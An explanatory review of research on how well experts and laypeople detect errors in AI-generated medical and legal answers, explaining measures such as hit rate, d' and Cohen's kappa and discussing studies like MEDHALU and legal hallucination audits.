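# How well experts and laypeople detect errors in AI answers

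## What does it mean to detect an error, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about medicine, law, programming and science in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or made up. Patients, clients, programmers, scientists and paid graders judge these answers, and their ratings help decide which models companies train further, how models rank publicly and which ones customers buy. It therefore matters whether these people can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Studies of this ability compare experts, who have training or professional practice in the field the question belongs to, with laypeople, who have neither in that field but may be well educated in others.

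A wrong answer about food allergies shows how laypeople and experts can detect errors in different ways. For *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write wrong but believable answers to health questions. Its answer to "Which foods cause most allergies?" was fresh fruit and vegetables with high acidity, such as tomatoes, strawberries and oranges, along with processed foods. It ended by recommending "a diet of fresh, natural fruits" to keep the risk of a reaction low. A layperson can catch the contradiction without knowing anything about allergies, because the answer recommends the same kind of food it warns about. An expert can also see that acidity is the wrong explanation. Food allergies are immune reactions, mostly to proteins, and the usual causes include milk, eggs, peanuts, tree nuts, fish and shellfish, none of which appear in the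 answer. If the closing advice were removed, an expert could still identify the error, but a layperson would have almost no way to notice it.

### Verdict, location and preference

"Detecting an error" can mean judging whether an answer is correct, identifying which words are wrong or, more loosely, preferring the better of two answers. People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

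Agarwal and colleagues had human raters read a question with its answer and choose yes or no to whether the answer was hallucinated or incorrect. After a yes, the rater gave a short reason, picked a type of error and copied the offending words into a box. A reader can correctly judge an answer to be wrong without knowing which claim is false. For example, someone who flags the allergy answer only because its ending contradicts its beginning may still believe that oranges are a leading cause of allergies.

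In a preference vote, the rater picks the better of two answers without having to take either step, and one answer wins even if both are wrong. These votes measure error detection only when someone already knows that one answer is right and the other is wrong.

People may also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos. When the researchers planted errors in its output, experts agreed with those errors much less than with the correct output. Yet the experts revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases without one. Counting only revisions would therefore have made it look as if the experts noticed almost none of the errors.

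### Hit rate, false alarm rate and d'

The two main measures for verdicts are the hit rate, the share of wrong answers that a rater flags as wrong, and the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that the rater flags as wrong. Neither means much alone, since a rater who flags every answer has a perfect hit rate but also flags every correct answer.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of correct answers accepted. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the same quantity as 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate. Guessing on yes/no verdicts would give a balanced accuracy of 50% on average. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be misleading when wrong and correct answers are unequal in number. In the MEDHALU collection, 1,539 of the 2,077 answers count as hallucinated, so a rater who flagged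 every answer without reading it would have 74% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

The other common summary, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies wherever people must tell two types of stimuli apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who check AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They separate sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

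The theory works like this. Every answer gives the reader some feeling that it is wrong, and the feeling varies from answer to answer. Wrong answers produce more of it on average, so the feelings form two overlapping bell curves, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The reader sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and flags whatever exceeds it. d' is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their spread:

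d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the rater cannot tell wrong answers from correct ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also measures where the threshold lies, using c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], which is positive for someone reluctant to flag answers as wrong. Both formulas assume that the two curves have equal spread, and d' has no finite value when either rate is 0 or 1.

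The *EduPanel* experts show why it helps to have both. They caught only 44% of the planted errors, but they also flagged just 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts distinguished errors from correct outputs fairly well but were reluctant to flag outputs as wrong.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong and the other 900 are correct. An expert and a layperson each read all of them. The expert has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, while the layperson has a hit rate of 0.60 and a false alarm rate of 0.40. The last row shows the same layperson after a scare story about AI made them more suspicious.

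| Invented rater | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Balanced accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% | 80% | 1.68 |
| Layperson | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 360 | 420 | 14% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Suspicious layperson | 0.80 | 0.63 | 80 | 568 | 648 | 12% | 58% | 0.51 |

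Most of the expert's flags are false alarms. This doesn't mean the expert is incompetent, because even a modest false alarm rate on 900 correct answers produces more flags than a high hit rate on 100 wrong ones. The answers the layperson flags are barely more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random, of which 10% would be wrong. A rater who never flagged anything would catch no errors but would still give 900 right verdicts, compared with the expert's 800.

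The suspicious layperson has learned nothing about the subject. They have lowered their threshold, so that more answers of both kinds exceed it, and they now catch as many errors as the expert does. The price is 568 false alarms where the expert raises 180. The two bell curves have not moved, so d' stays at 0.51. (Balanced accuracy slips a little as the threshold moves, which is one reason to report d' as well.)

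This mistake is a real risk in research on misinformation. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) compares it to marking essays. Higham had taught in Canada, where the average student essay earned about 70%. In Britain 70% is a first-class mark, so he re-marked his first batch there, aiming for an average of about 62%. This changed the marks without changing his opinion of any essay.

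The three psychologists then reanalysed an experiment on *Bad News*, an online game that trains players to recognise fake news. The original analysis compared average reliability ratings before and after the game and found an improvement, because ratings of fake headlines fell further than ratings of true ones. Higham and colleagues instead calculated the area under the curve, which amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a better rating than a randomly chosen fake one. It was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after, a difference well within random variation. Players had clearly raised their threshold for rating a headline as reliable, whether it was true or fake.

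Training can also improve discrimination without making people more sceptical across the board. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) found this for games and videos in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Sander van der Linden is an author of both this analysis and the original *Bad News* experiment, but 33 experiments are still stronger evidence than the reanalysis of one. Other interventions seem to work less well. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested existing strategies such as fact-checks and media literacy tips on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The strategies reduced misperceptions but also made people more sceptical.

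All of that concerns news. For AI answers, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports that a warning helped participants recognise hallucinations without changing how they judged genuine answers, as it should if they were telling the two apart. Measuring only their judgements of hallucinated answers could not have shown whether the warning had this effect or just made them more suspicious of every answer.

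### Where the ground truth comes from

Every figure above depends on knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers score verdicts against a standard called the ground truth, and flaws in that standard distort the hit and false alarm rates.

| Ground truth | How it settles the matter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Researchers compare the AI answer with an answer key or reference text | Keys contain mistakes and go out of date, and they suit tidy questions with a single answer |
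| Planted error | Researchers, or a model on their instructions, write an error into an answer | It may be easier or harder to spot than a natural error, and the answer may contain other errors that nobody planted |
| Executable test | A computer runs the code and compares the result with the expected one | Code can pass and still fail in a case that nobody tested, and a bad test rejects good code |
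| Formal proof | A program checks every logical step | The formal statement may differ from what the questioner meant, and most questions have no formal statement |
| Expert panel | Several experts settle on a verdict | The panel may share a mistake |

Agarwal and colleagues chose planted errors over questions with known answers partly because, they argue, medical exam questions are clear-cut, while real patients ask vague questions and leave out details. But their labels depend on what they told GPT-3.5 to write. One question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken ear drum, and the full answer is "Be very careful. Hydrogen peroxide can damage you." This is labeled a hallucination because it doesn't answer the question, so a rater who considers it useless but true, and doesn't flag it, is counted as missing an error.

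A study that defines an expert panel's verdict as the truth cannot measure the panel's own errors. If the panel is wrong, a rater who makes the same mistake is marked right, and one who notices it is marked wrong. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, which scored GPT-5 against the consensus of human reviewers, therefore treats the model's hits and false alarms as measures of alignment with the reviewers' results. Such a study can show that a layperson or a model disagrees with experts, but researchers need one of the other standards in the table to measure how often expert opinion is factually wrong.

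*MEDHALU* used experts both as test subjects and as a standard for grading models. It checked their verdicts on each answer against the label attached to that answer, and the experts were sometimes wrong. It then graded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on locating errors by comparing the passages they marked with those the experts had marked. If an expert marked the wrong sentence, the scoring could not reveal the mistake, and a model that marked the right one would have lost credit.

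### Degrees of expertise

An "expert" can be a student who has learned the field, a practitioner who works in it, or a specialist who has worked on the exact topic of the question. Agarwal and colleagues recruited their 30 medical experts through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and required at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, worked with scientists who had 10 to 45 years of research experience and who judged answers about their own papers. Because the two groups differ so much in expertise, the hit rate of one is a poor guide to the hit rate of the other.

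One of those scientists' questions concerned "BVI noise". The model expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and discussed the wrong physics. A careful layperson might notice that the initials don't fit. An engineering student might also recognize that a boundary value problem is a kind of mathematical problem, not a source of noise. It takes knowledge of rotor acoustics to recognize that BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, in which a rotor blade meets swirling air shed by another blade, and that the explanation should involve dipole terms instead of the monopole terms the model described.

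General education or knowledge of AI does not close this gap. One answer about the testing of a microphone array left out the main trial. The team's model developer noted that crucial information was missing, but the scientist could name the missing trial and also saw that the answer gave the tests in the wrong order.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Many studies also report inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict. Agreement differs from accuracy because two raters who share a misconception will agree on the wrong verdict. Raw agreement can also be high by chance. If two people each flag a random tenth of the answers without reading any, they will agree on about 82% of them, mostly because both accept the same answers.

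Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement expected by luck, and divides the result by the most that could have been gained over luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. The correction for chance can be large. Two raters who agree on 90% of answers have a kappa of 0.80 if each flags half of them, but only 0.44 if each flags a tenth. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with more than two raters and with missing ratings, and on a graded scale it can be set to count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

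Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, because its correction only lowers the figure, and this lets us check some published results. Agarwal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.83, which they describe as agreement between their experts and the GPT-3.5 answers, and they take it as proof that the planted errors are present. But their experts' accuracy against the labels, which is a measure of raw agreement, is 81% on the easiest of the three question sets and lower on the other two. The 0.83 must therefore describe some other comparison, possibly agreement among the three experts who read each batch.

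## How much better are medical experts than laypeople at spotting wrong medical answers?

The most direct comparison available comes from MEDHALU, the collection of deliberately wrong answers that includes the one about food allergies. People with health or medical degrees judged AI answers somewhat better than people without them. Their balanced accuracy was 4 to 12 percentage points higher, depending on the questions.

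Agarwal and colleagues drew 500 question-answer pairs from the collection and split them into ten batches of 50. Three experts and three laypeople read each batch, for a total of 30 experts and 30 laypeople. They had two hours per batch, or an average of 2.4 minutes per answer. All were native English speakers living in Britain, and the laypeople had no degree or background in healthcare.

The pairs come from three sets of questions. HealthQA has short questions, such as "What are the symptoms of tonsillitis?", which medical experts wrote from articles on the health website Patient. MedicationQA has equally short questions from the public, mostly about drugs. The LiveQA questions are messages that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine. They average 42 words and can include personal details. In one, an airport worker asks when they can go back to work without exposing people to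 shingles.

| Question set | Experts' balanced accuracy | Laypeople's balanced accuracy | Gap in points | Experts' hit rate / false alarm rate (estimated) | Laypeople's hit rate / false alarm rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | 84% | 75% | 9 | 78% / 10% | 59% / 9% |
| MedicationQA | 73% | 61% | 12 | 73% / 27% | 55% / 33% |
| LiveQA | 58% | 54% | 4 | 60% / 44% | 47% / 39% |

The balanced accuracies are the paper's "macro recall" figures. The hit and false alarm rates are estimates calculated from raw accuracy, balanced accuracy and the share of answers that are wrong. This is possible because the two accuracy measures weight correct and wrong answers differently. The calculation assumes that the 500 sampled answers contain the same share of errors as the full collection. The estimates fit other figures in the paper only roughly, so differences of a few points mean little.

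Even so, the experts' estimated advantage comes mostly from catching more wrong answers. They caught 13 to 19 more of every hundred than the laypeople did, while the two groups' false alarm rates were similar in every comparison. On HealthQA, the laypeople missed about four in ten wrong answers and the experts missed about two in ten.

On LiveQA, neither group did much better than guessing. If the sample was proportional, only about 60 of the 500 pairs came from this set, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. The paper gives no margins of error. The length of the questions may also matter, because a rater has to decide whether an answer suits one person's circumstances, and some answers count as wrong only because they don't address the question.

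### Weaknesses in the MEDHALU comparison

Experts' raw accuracy was 81% on HealthQA, 73% on MedicationQA and 59% on LiveQA, while laypeople's was 67%, 58% and 51%. Marking every answer as wrong would have given a raw accuracy of 75%, 74% and 71%. Experts beat that baseline only on HealthQA, and laypeople did not beat it on any set. On balanced accuracy, however, both groups beat it on all three sets.

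About 74% of the answers were wrong, and this high share also makes a rater's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. For MedicationQA, an estimated 89% of the answers that experts flagged were wrong, compared with about 83% of those that laypeople flagged. If only 10% of answers were wrong, and hit and false alarm rates stayed the same, these figures would fall to about 23% and 16%.

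The share of errors in chatbots' medical answers depends heavily on what people ask. In an audit of five chatbots, two experts in each field rated 49.6% of 250 answers as problematic, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. But the researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate for everyday questions is probably lower.

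Fourteen of the 30 experts in MEDHALU had only an undergraduate degree, although some of them may have been practising physicians, since most doctors in Britain qualify with an undergraduate degree. The experts did not need experience of treating patients to take part, so a panel of only practising doctors might have done better.

The experts told Agarwal and colleagues that they had reached their verdicts by combining what they knew with checks on UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice, two reference works for clinicians, and on public sites such as WebMD and the NHS website. Their scores therefore measure both their knowledge and their ability to find and use a good source. Laypeople can use the public sites too, but they may not know which claims need checking.

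A bigger problem is that GPT-3.5 wrote the errors on request, working from each question and its correct answer. Its prompt included an example about when a mother can feed her baby after labour. The correct answer was as soon as possible, and the wrong one told her to wait at least 24 hours so that the baby's digestive system could develop. An error like this reverses the whole advice, whereas a chatbot's natural error may be one wrong dose in an otherwise sound page. This difference could bias the comparison in either direction. Blatant errors probably help laypeople more than experts, which would make the gap wider for subtle errors, but experts in a hurry can also miss a wrong dose.

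The paper also doesn't explain where the 538 correct answers came from, since it describes prompts only for the three kinds of wrong answer. If the correct ones were the original answers from health websites, raters could have told them apart from GPT-3.5's wrong answers partly by style, which would inflate both groups' scores.

The version published in 2026 repeats the doubtful kappa of 0.83. The estimated rates imply a kappa between the experts' verdicts and the labels of only about 0.57 on HealthQA, 0.40 on MedicationQA and 0.14 on LiveQA. Its ethics section also mentions six medical experts, while the rest of the paper reports 30. Neither discrepancy directly affects the detection scores, but a replication is needed to establish the exact size of the gap between experts and laypeople.

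### What laypeople accept

Errors that a model makes on its own seem to be much harder for laypeople to spot. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer them, and had GPT-3 answer each one without telling it to make mistakes. (NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.) Four practising physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. They put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

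The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 laypeople each. Each participant read ten answers drawn at random from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors. In the second experiment, the researchers didn't tell participants who had written each answer.

| Kind of answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness, 1 to 5 | Completeness, 1 to 5 | Would follow the advice, 1 to 5 |
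|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

If low-accuracy answers count as wrong and high-accuracy ones as correct, the laypeople called 13% of wrong answers invalid (the hit rate) and 5% of correct ones (the false alarm rate). This gives a balanced accuracy of 54% and a d' of about 0.52. They could distinguish wrong answers from correct ones a little, but they rarely called any answer invalid.

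The doctors' answers did worst, probably in large part because of how they were written. Many HealthTap replies are hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor replied that it would not, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". A layperson who knows nothing about collapsed lungs may well find GPT-3's answer more balanced.

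The 13% hit rate may understate how well laypeople detect errors, though, because an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician calling it inaccurate. This happened if three physicians chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". A participant who accepted such an answer may not have missed any error.

The physicians who set the labels also knew that they were reading AI answers, and a further experiment suggests that this affected their ratings. Three of the four also rated doctors' answers, again knowing the source. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated the same material without being told who had written it. The six gave AI and doctors' answers similar marks for accuracy, strength and completeness, while the three who knew the source marked the AI answers significantly lower on all three measures. Part of the difference could be that those three were harsher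 raters, but Shekar and colleagues read it as a bias against answers known to come from AI. If they are right, some answers were put in the low-accuracy group only because the physicians knew they came from AI.

Laypeople responded to the stated source too, but less. In the third experiment, the researchers told participants that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had actually written them. The "doctor" label increased trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones.

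Laypeople did considerably better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026, *But it sounded confident*) showed 115 members of the public 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Each complaint had two accurate conversations and one inaccurate one. If disagreeing with "I think the advice is accurate" counts as flagging an error, participants flagged the inaccurate conversations 58% of the time and the accurate ones 14% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 72%.

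The survey showed everyone the conversations in the same order, which probably helped participants. The inaccurate conversation was always the second of three about the same complaint, so they had just read sound advice to compare it with. An AI tool wrote the conversations, and the two researchers decided which were accurate without having a clinician check them.

Participants' ability to spot wrong advice varied widely by complaint. About 77% rejected it for heartburn and 71% for the feverish child, but only 42% did for chest pain and for headache with disturbed vision. The chest pain result is worrying because chest pain can be an emergency, while heartburn rarely is. People's confidence in their own understanding of health information made no significant difference to how much they trusted the advice, so feeling well informed seems to be a poor substitute for training.

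### Flag rates without a ground truth

Some studies compare more and less experienced clinicians by counting how many answers each flags. This method needs no answer key, but it cannot show who is the better judge.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 consecutive medication questions, in the original German, that hospital staff had sent to the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in Germany in 2023. Three physicians read each chatbot answer beside the centre's own reply and noted whether either contained factual errors. The paper labels the physicians "beginner", "advanced" and "expert", although all three are experts compared with a patient.

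| Evaluator | Professional experience | Chatbot answers flagged | Physicians' answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 year | 32 of 70 (45.7%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| Advanced | 4 years | 23 of 70 (32.9%) | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Expert | 23 years | 39 of 70 (55.7%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that detection reflected expertise, since the specialist found the most errors. But the physician with one year of experience flagged more chatbot answers than the one with four, and nobody established which flags were right. If the 39 chatbot answers that the specialist flagged were exactly the wrong ones, the physician with four years of experience missed at least 16 errors. If only the 23 that this physician flagged were wrong, the specialist raised at least 16 false alarms. The specialist also flagged the most answers by physicians, which could equally reflect a better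 ability to detect errors or a lower threshold for calling something an error.

The evaluators' comments suggest that they had different thresholds for calling something an error, and some counted omissions. An investigator who was not one of the three evaluators selected the physicians' most serious errors, which were also omissions, such as not mentioning that ramipril, a blood pressure drug, can raise potassium dangerously in a patient who also takes potassium. The worst chatbot errors, selected by a second investigator, were false statements. The chatbot described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. A patient who has never heard of either drug has no reason to doubt these claims, which a pharmacologist could reject from memory.

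The three physicians agreed too little about factual errors for their verdicts to count as even moderately reliable (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.486, and the study required 0.667). But they agreed almost completely on which answer was better, choosing the physician-written one in 97% to 100% of cases. They also recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, although the study tried to hide the source, so distrust of chatbots may have led them to flag some of the errors. Because there was only one physician at each level, personal habits could account for all the differences between them.

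In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, Çağlar, Özdemir Kaçer and colleagues (2025) asked 32 paediatricians and 32 paediatric pulmonologists (children's lung specialists) to judge ChatGPT-4o's answers to ten common questions from parents about children's coughs. All of the doctors practised in Türkiye and had at least five years of clinical experience. The pulmonologists said something was wrong with an answer in 99 of their 320 judgements (31%), compared with 35 of 320 (11%) for the paediatricians. The study provides the numbers that Krichevsky and colleagues lacked, but it has the same gap in its ground truth.

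With 32 people in each group, individual habits are unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The specialists may have noticed faults that the generalists missed, as Çağlar and colleagues suggest, or they may demand more of an answer in their own field. If all ten answers were sound, the paediatricians were the better judges. If all ten contained a fault, the pulmonologists were better, but they still missed it more than two-thirds of the time. At most 13 of the 32 pulmonologists flagged any one answer, so each time either a majority missed a fault or a sizeable minority flagged a sound answer, assuming that each answer was clearly one or the other. Çağlar and colleagues accept that open clinical controversies may explain some of the disagreement.

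The flags also fit poorly with the same people's ratings. The pulmonologists rated the answer on how to stop a child coughing at night the most dangerous of the ten, with a median of 8 on a ten-point scale, and gave it 2.5 for trustworthiness. Only 8 of them said anything was wrong with it, while 11 flagged the answer on types of cough, which scored 8 for trustworthiness and 3 for danger. Perhaps some thought the first answer contained only true statements but would lead parents to do something harmful.

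### Which questions widen the gap

The topic of a question is a poor guide to how far specialists and generalists will differ. On the night-time cough answer, the paediatricians' median trust was 5 and the pulmonologists' was 2.5. On an almost identical question, about what to do with a child who coughs while sleeping, both groups gave the answer a 7, so the particular answer ChatGPT wrote mattered more than the topic.

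The gap between experts and laypeople also depends on what they are judging. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) had experts and non-experts mark each step of AI answers to medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes, as correct or incorrect. Two experts agreed with each other on 85% to 96% of steps, depending on the kind of step, while an expert and a non-expert agreed on 67% to 91%. The difference between these two rates was about 4 percentage points for one kind of step and more than 22 for another. For errors of numerical precision, the non-experts' labels matched the experts' 93.5% of the time. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, but it makes sense that someone without medical training can check a number and still fail to see that the wrong formula produced it.

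The gap between experts and laypeople also varies by question type in MEDHALU. The 12-point gap is on questions mostly about medication, which often require knowing what a particular drug does. Laypeople did quite well on their own on HealthQA's short general questions, while almost everyone did poorly on the long personal messages.

### Comparisons with newer models

The wrong answers in MEDHALU came from GPT-3.5, so the comparison is old by the standards of this field. More recent work has shown a single set of answers to both clinicians and laypeople, but has not asked both groups to find the errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without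 knowing which model wrote each one.

The physicians scored medical accuracy, completeness, potential harm and other qualities, and marked any made-up facts. The laypeople scored how easy each answer was to understand, how easily they could act on it and how trustworthy it seemed. Correlating the two sets of scores can show whether laypeople trusted less accurate answers less, but not how often they spotted wrong answers, because they had no way to say that an answer was wrong.

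Research on how patients see AI answers has mostly measured their manner. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, none of them a randomised trial. Eight measured empathy and two measured trust. The review excluded studies concerned only with diagnostic accuracy, which partly explains the emphasis on manner. In one of the ten studies, evaluators judged 45.1% of chatbot replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. Empathy ratings are a risky guide to whether an answer is true. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a wider review, notes that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with lower agreement with the scientific consensus and a greater potential for harm.

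## Do lawyers catch legal errors that clients miss?

Lawyers probably catch more errors in legal answers than their clients do, but the size of the gap is unknown. No study found so far has lawyers and laypeople judge the same legal answers for correctness, as MEDHALU did for medical ones. Some studies have asked laypeople whose advice they would follow, and others have had legal experts grade AI answers without a lay comparison group. Court records contain many examples of lawyers who filed AI errors, but they can't show how many errors lawyers caught.

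### Which errors can a layperson look up?

Legal answers rely on authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions, and anyone can check whether an authority exists. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited many court decisions ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that looks up American cases by citation. A client could enter an invented citation and find no matching case as easily as a lawyer could.

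Other errors are harder to catch. As Hicks explains, a reader has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point. To check whether a later court has overturned a case, a reader needs a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated it, and commercial citators require a paid subscription. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice an argument that concedes something needlessly. The table adds two more errors, the wrong jurisdiction and a missing deadline, and shows which errors can be caught by looking something up and which require legal judgement.

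| Error | What a layperson can look up | What takes legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Whether the citation leads to a real case | Very little |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | The text of the decision | Telling what the court decided from the arguments it merely described |
| Wrong jurisdiction | Which court decided the case, or where a statute applies | Whether that decision binds the court that would hear this dispute |
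| Outdated law | The current text of a statute or, with a citator, a case's later history | Whether the change affects this point and these events |
| Missing deadline | The time limit, for someone who knows there is one | Realising that a limit applies, and when the clock started |
| Argument that hurts the client | Almost nothing | Knowing what the client could have kept |

A missing deadline is especially hard for a layperson to notice because everything the answer does say may be true. Someone who asks how to sue a builder might get sound advice on collecting evidence and filing a claim, but no mention of a time limit for filing. They could find the limit with a quick search, but nothing in the answer would prompt them to look.

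Laypeople may not need much legal training to spot errors if they have the right answer in front of them. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's legal answers using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They considered reliable grading feasible without specialised legal expertise, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.88. Clients have no official answer to check against, though, and an answer's relevance is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the correlation between an individual answer's relevance to the question and its correctness was only 0.08.

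### Whose advice would laypeople follow?

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared laypeople's reactions to legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit legal advice forum. Three lawyers, each a specialist in one of these fields, answered the questions without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

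In the first two experiments, participants read one answer to each question, half written by lawyers and half by ChatGPT. They then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | Told who wrote the advice? | Average rating, ChatGPT-4o | Average rating, lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1 | 50 | Yes | 7.42 | 7.30 |
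| 2 | 78 | No | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When participants didn't know the source, they preferred ChatGPT's advice by half a point or less on a nine-point scale, and the second experiment replicated this preference. When they did know, the difference wasn't significant. Both kinds of advice received high ratings, which may matter more because they suggest that people would act on most of what they read.

Readability probably doesn't explain the preference. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but they were harder to read by a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they didn't test this. The format was also unfamiliar to the lawyers, since lawyers rarely advise a client in one paragraph.

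In a third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely it was that a lawyer or a language model had written each text. They recognised the source slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve (the same measure as in the *Bad News* reanalysis) of 0.59, where guessing would give 0.50.

None of the three experiments measured error detection. The first two measured a kind of preference, and the third measured whether people could recognise the source of the advice. The researchers did not check whether any of the advice was accurate. A person could recognise ChatGPT's writing every time without knowing which of its answers, or the lawyers', were wrong.

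Some pairs of answers conflict in ways a client would struggle to notice. One homeowner said the council had rejected their metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its colour and material don't matter unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a client who followed ChatGPT's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Participants saw only one of these answers, and complying with the council would probably have sounded sensible to anyone who didn't know the rule.

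### What do experts find when they grade legal answers?

The best-known expert grading of legal AI is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Stanford and Yale, put just over 200 questions to three commercial legal research tools and scored every response by hand, using their own legal expertise. They first coded each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then coded the correct ones by how well the cited sources supported them.

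One of the researchers' examples is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is correct. It is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites nothing. The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This standard is stricter than checking whether the cited cases exist, which matters because LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free".

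By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. These rates are now out of date. The team ran its tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool soon afterwards.

A simple lookup would have missed many of the errors. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided. It also treated a defendant's announcement as the court's view. Sometimes it stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had nothing to check.

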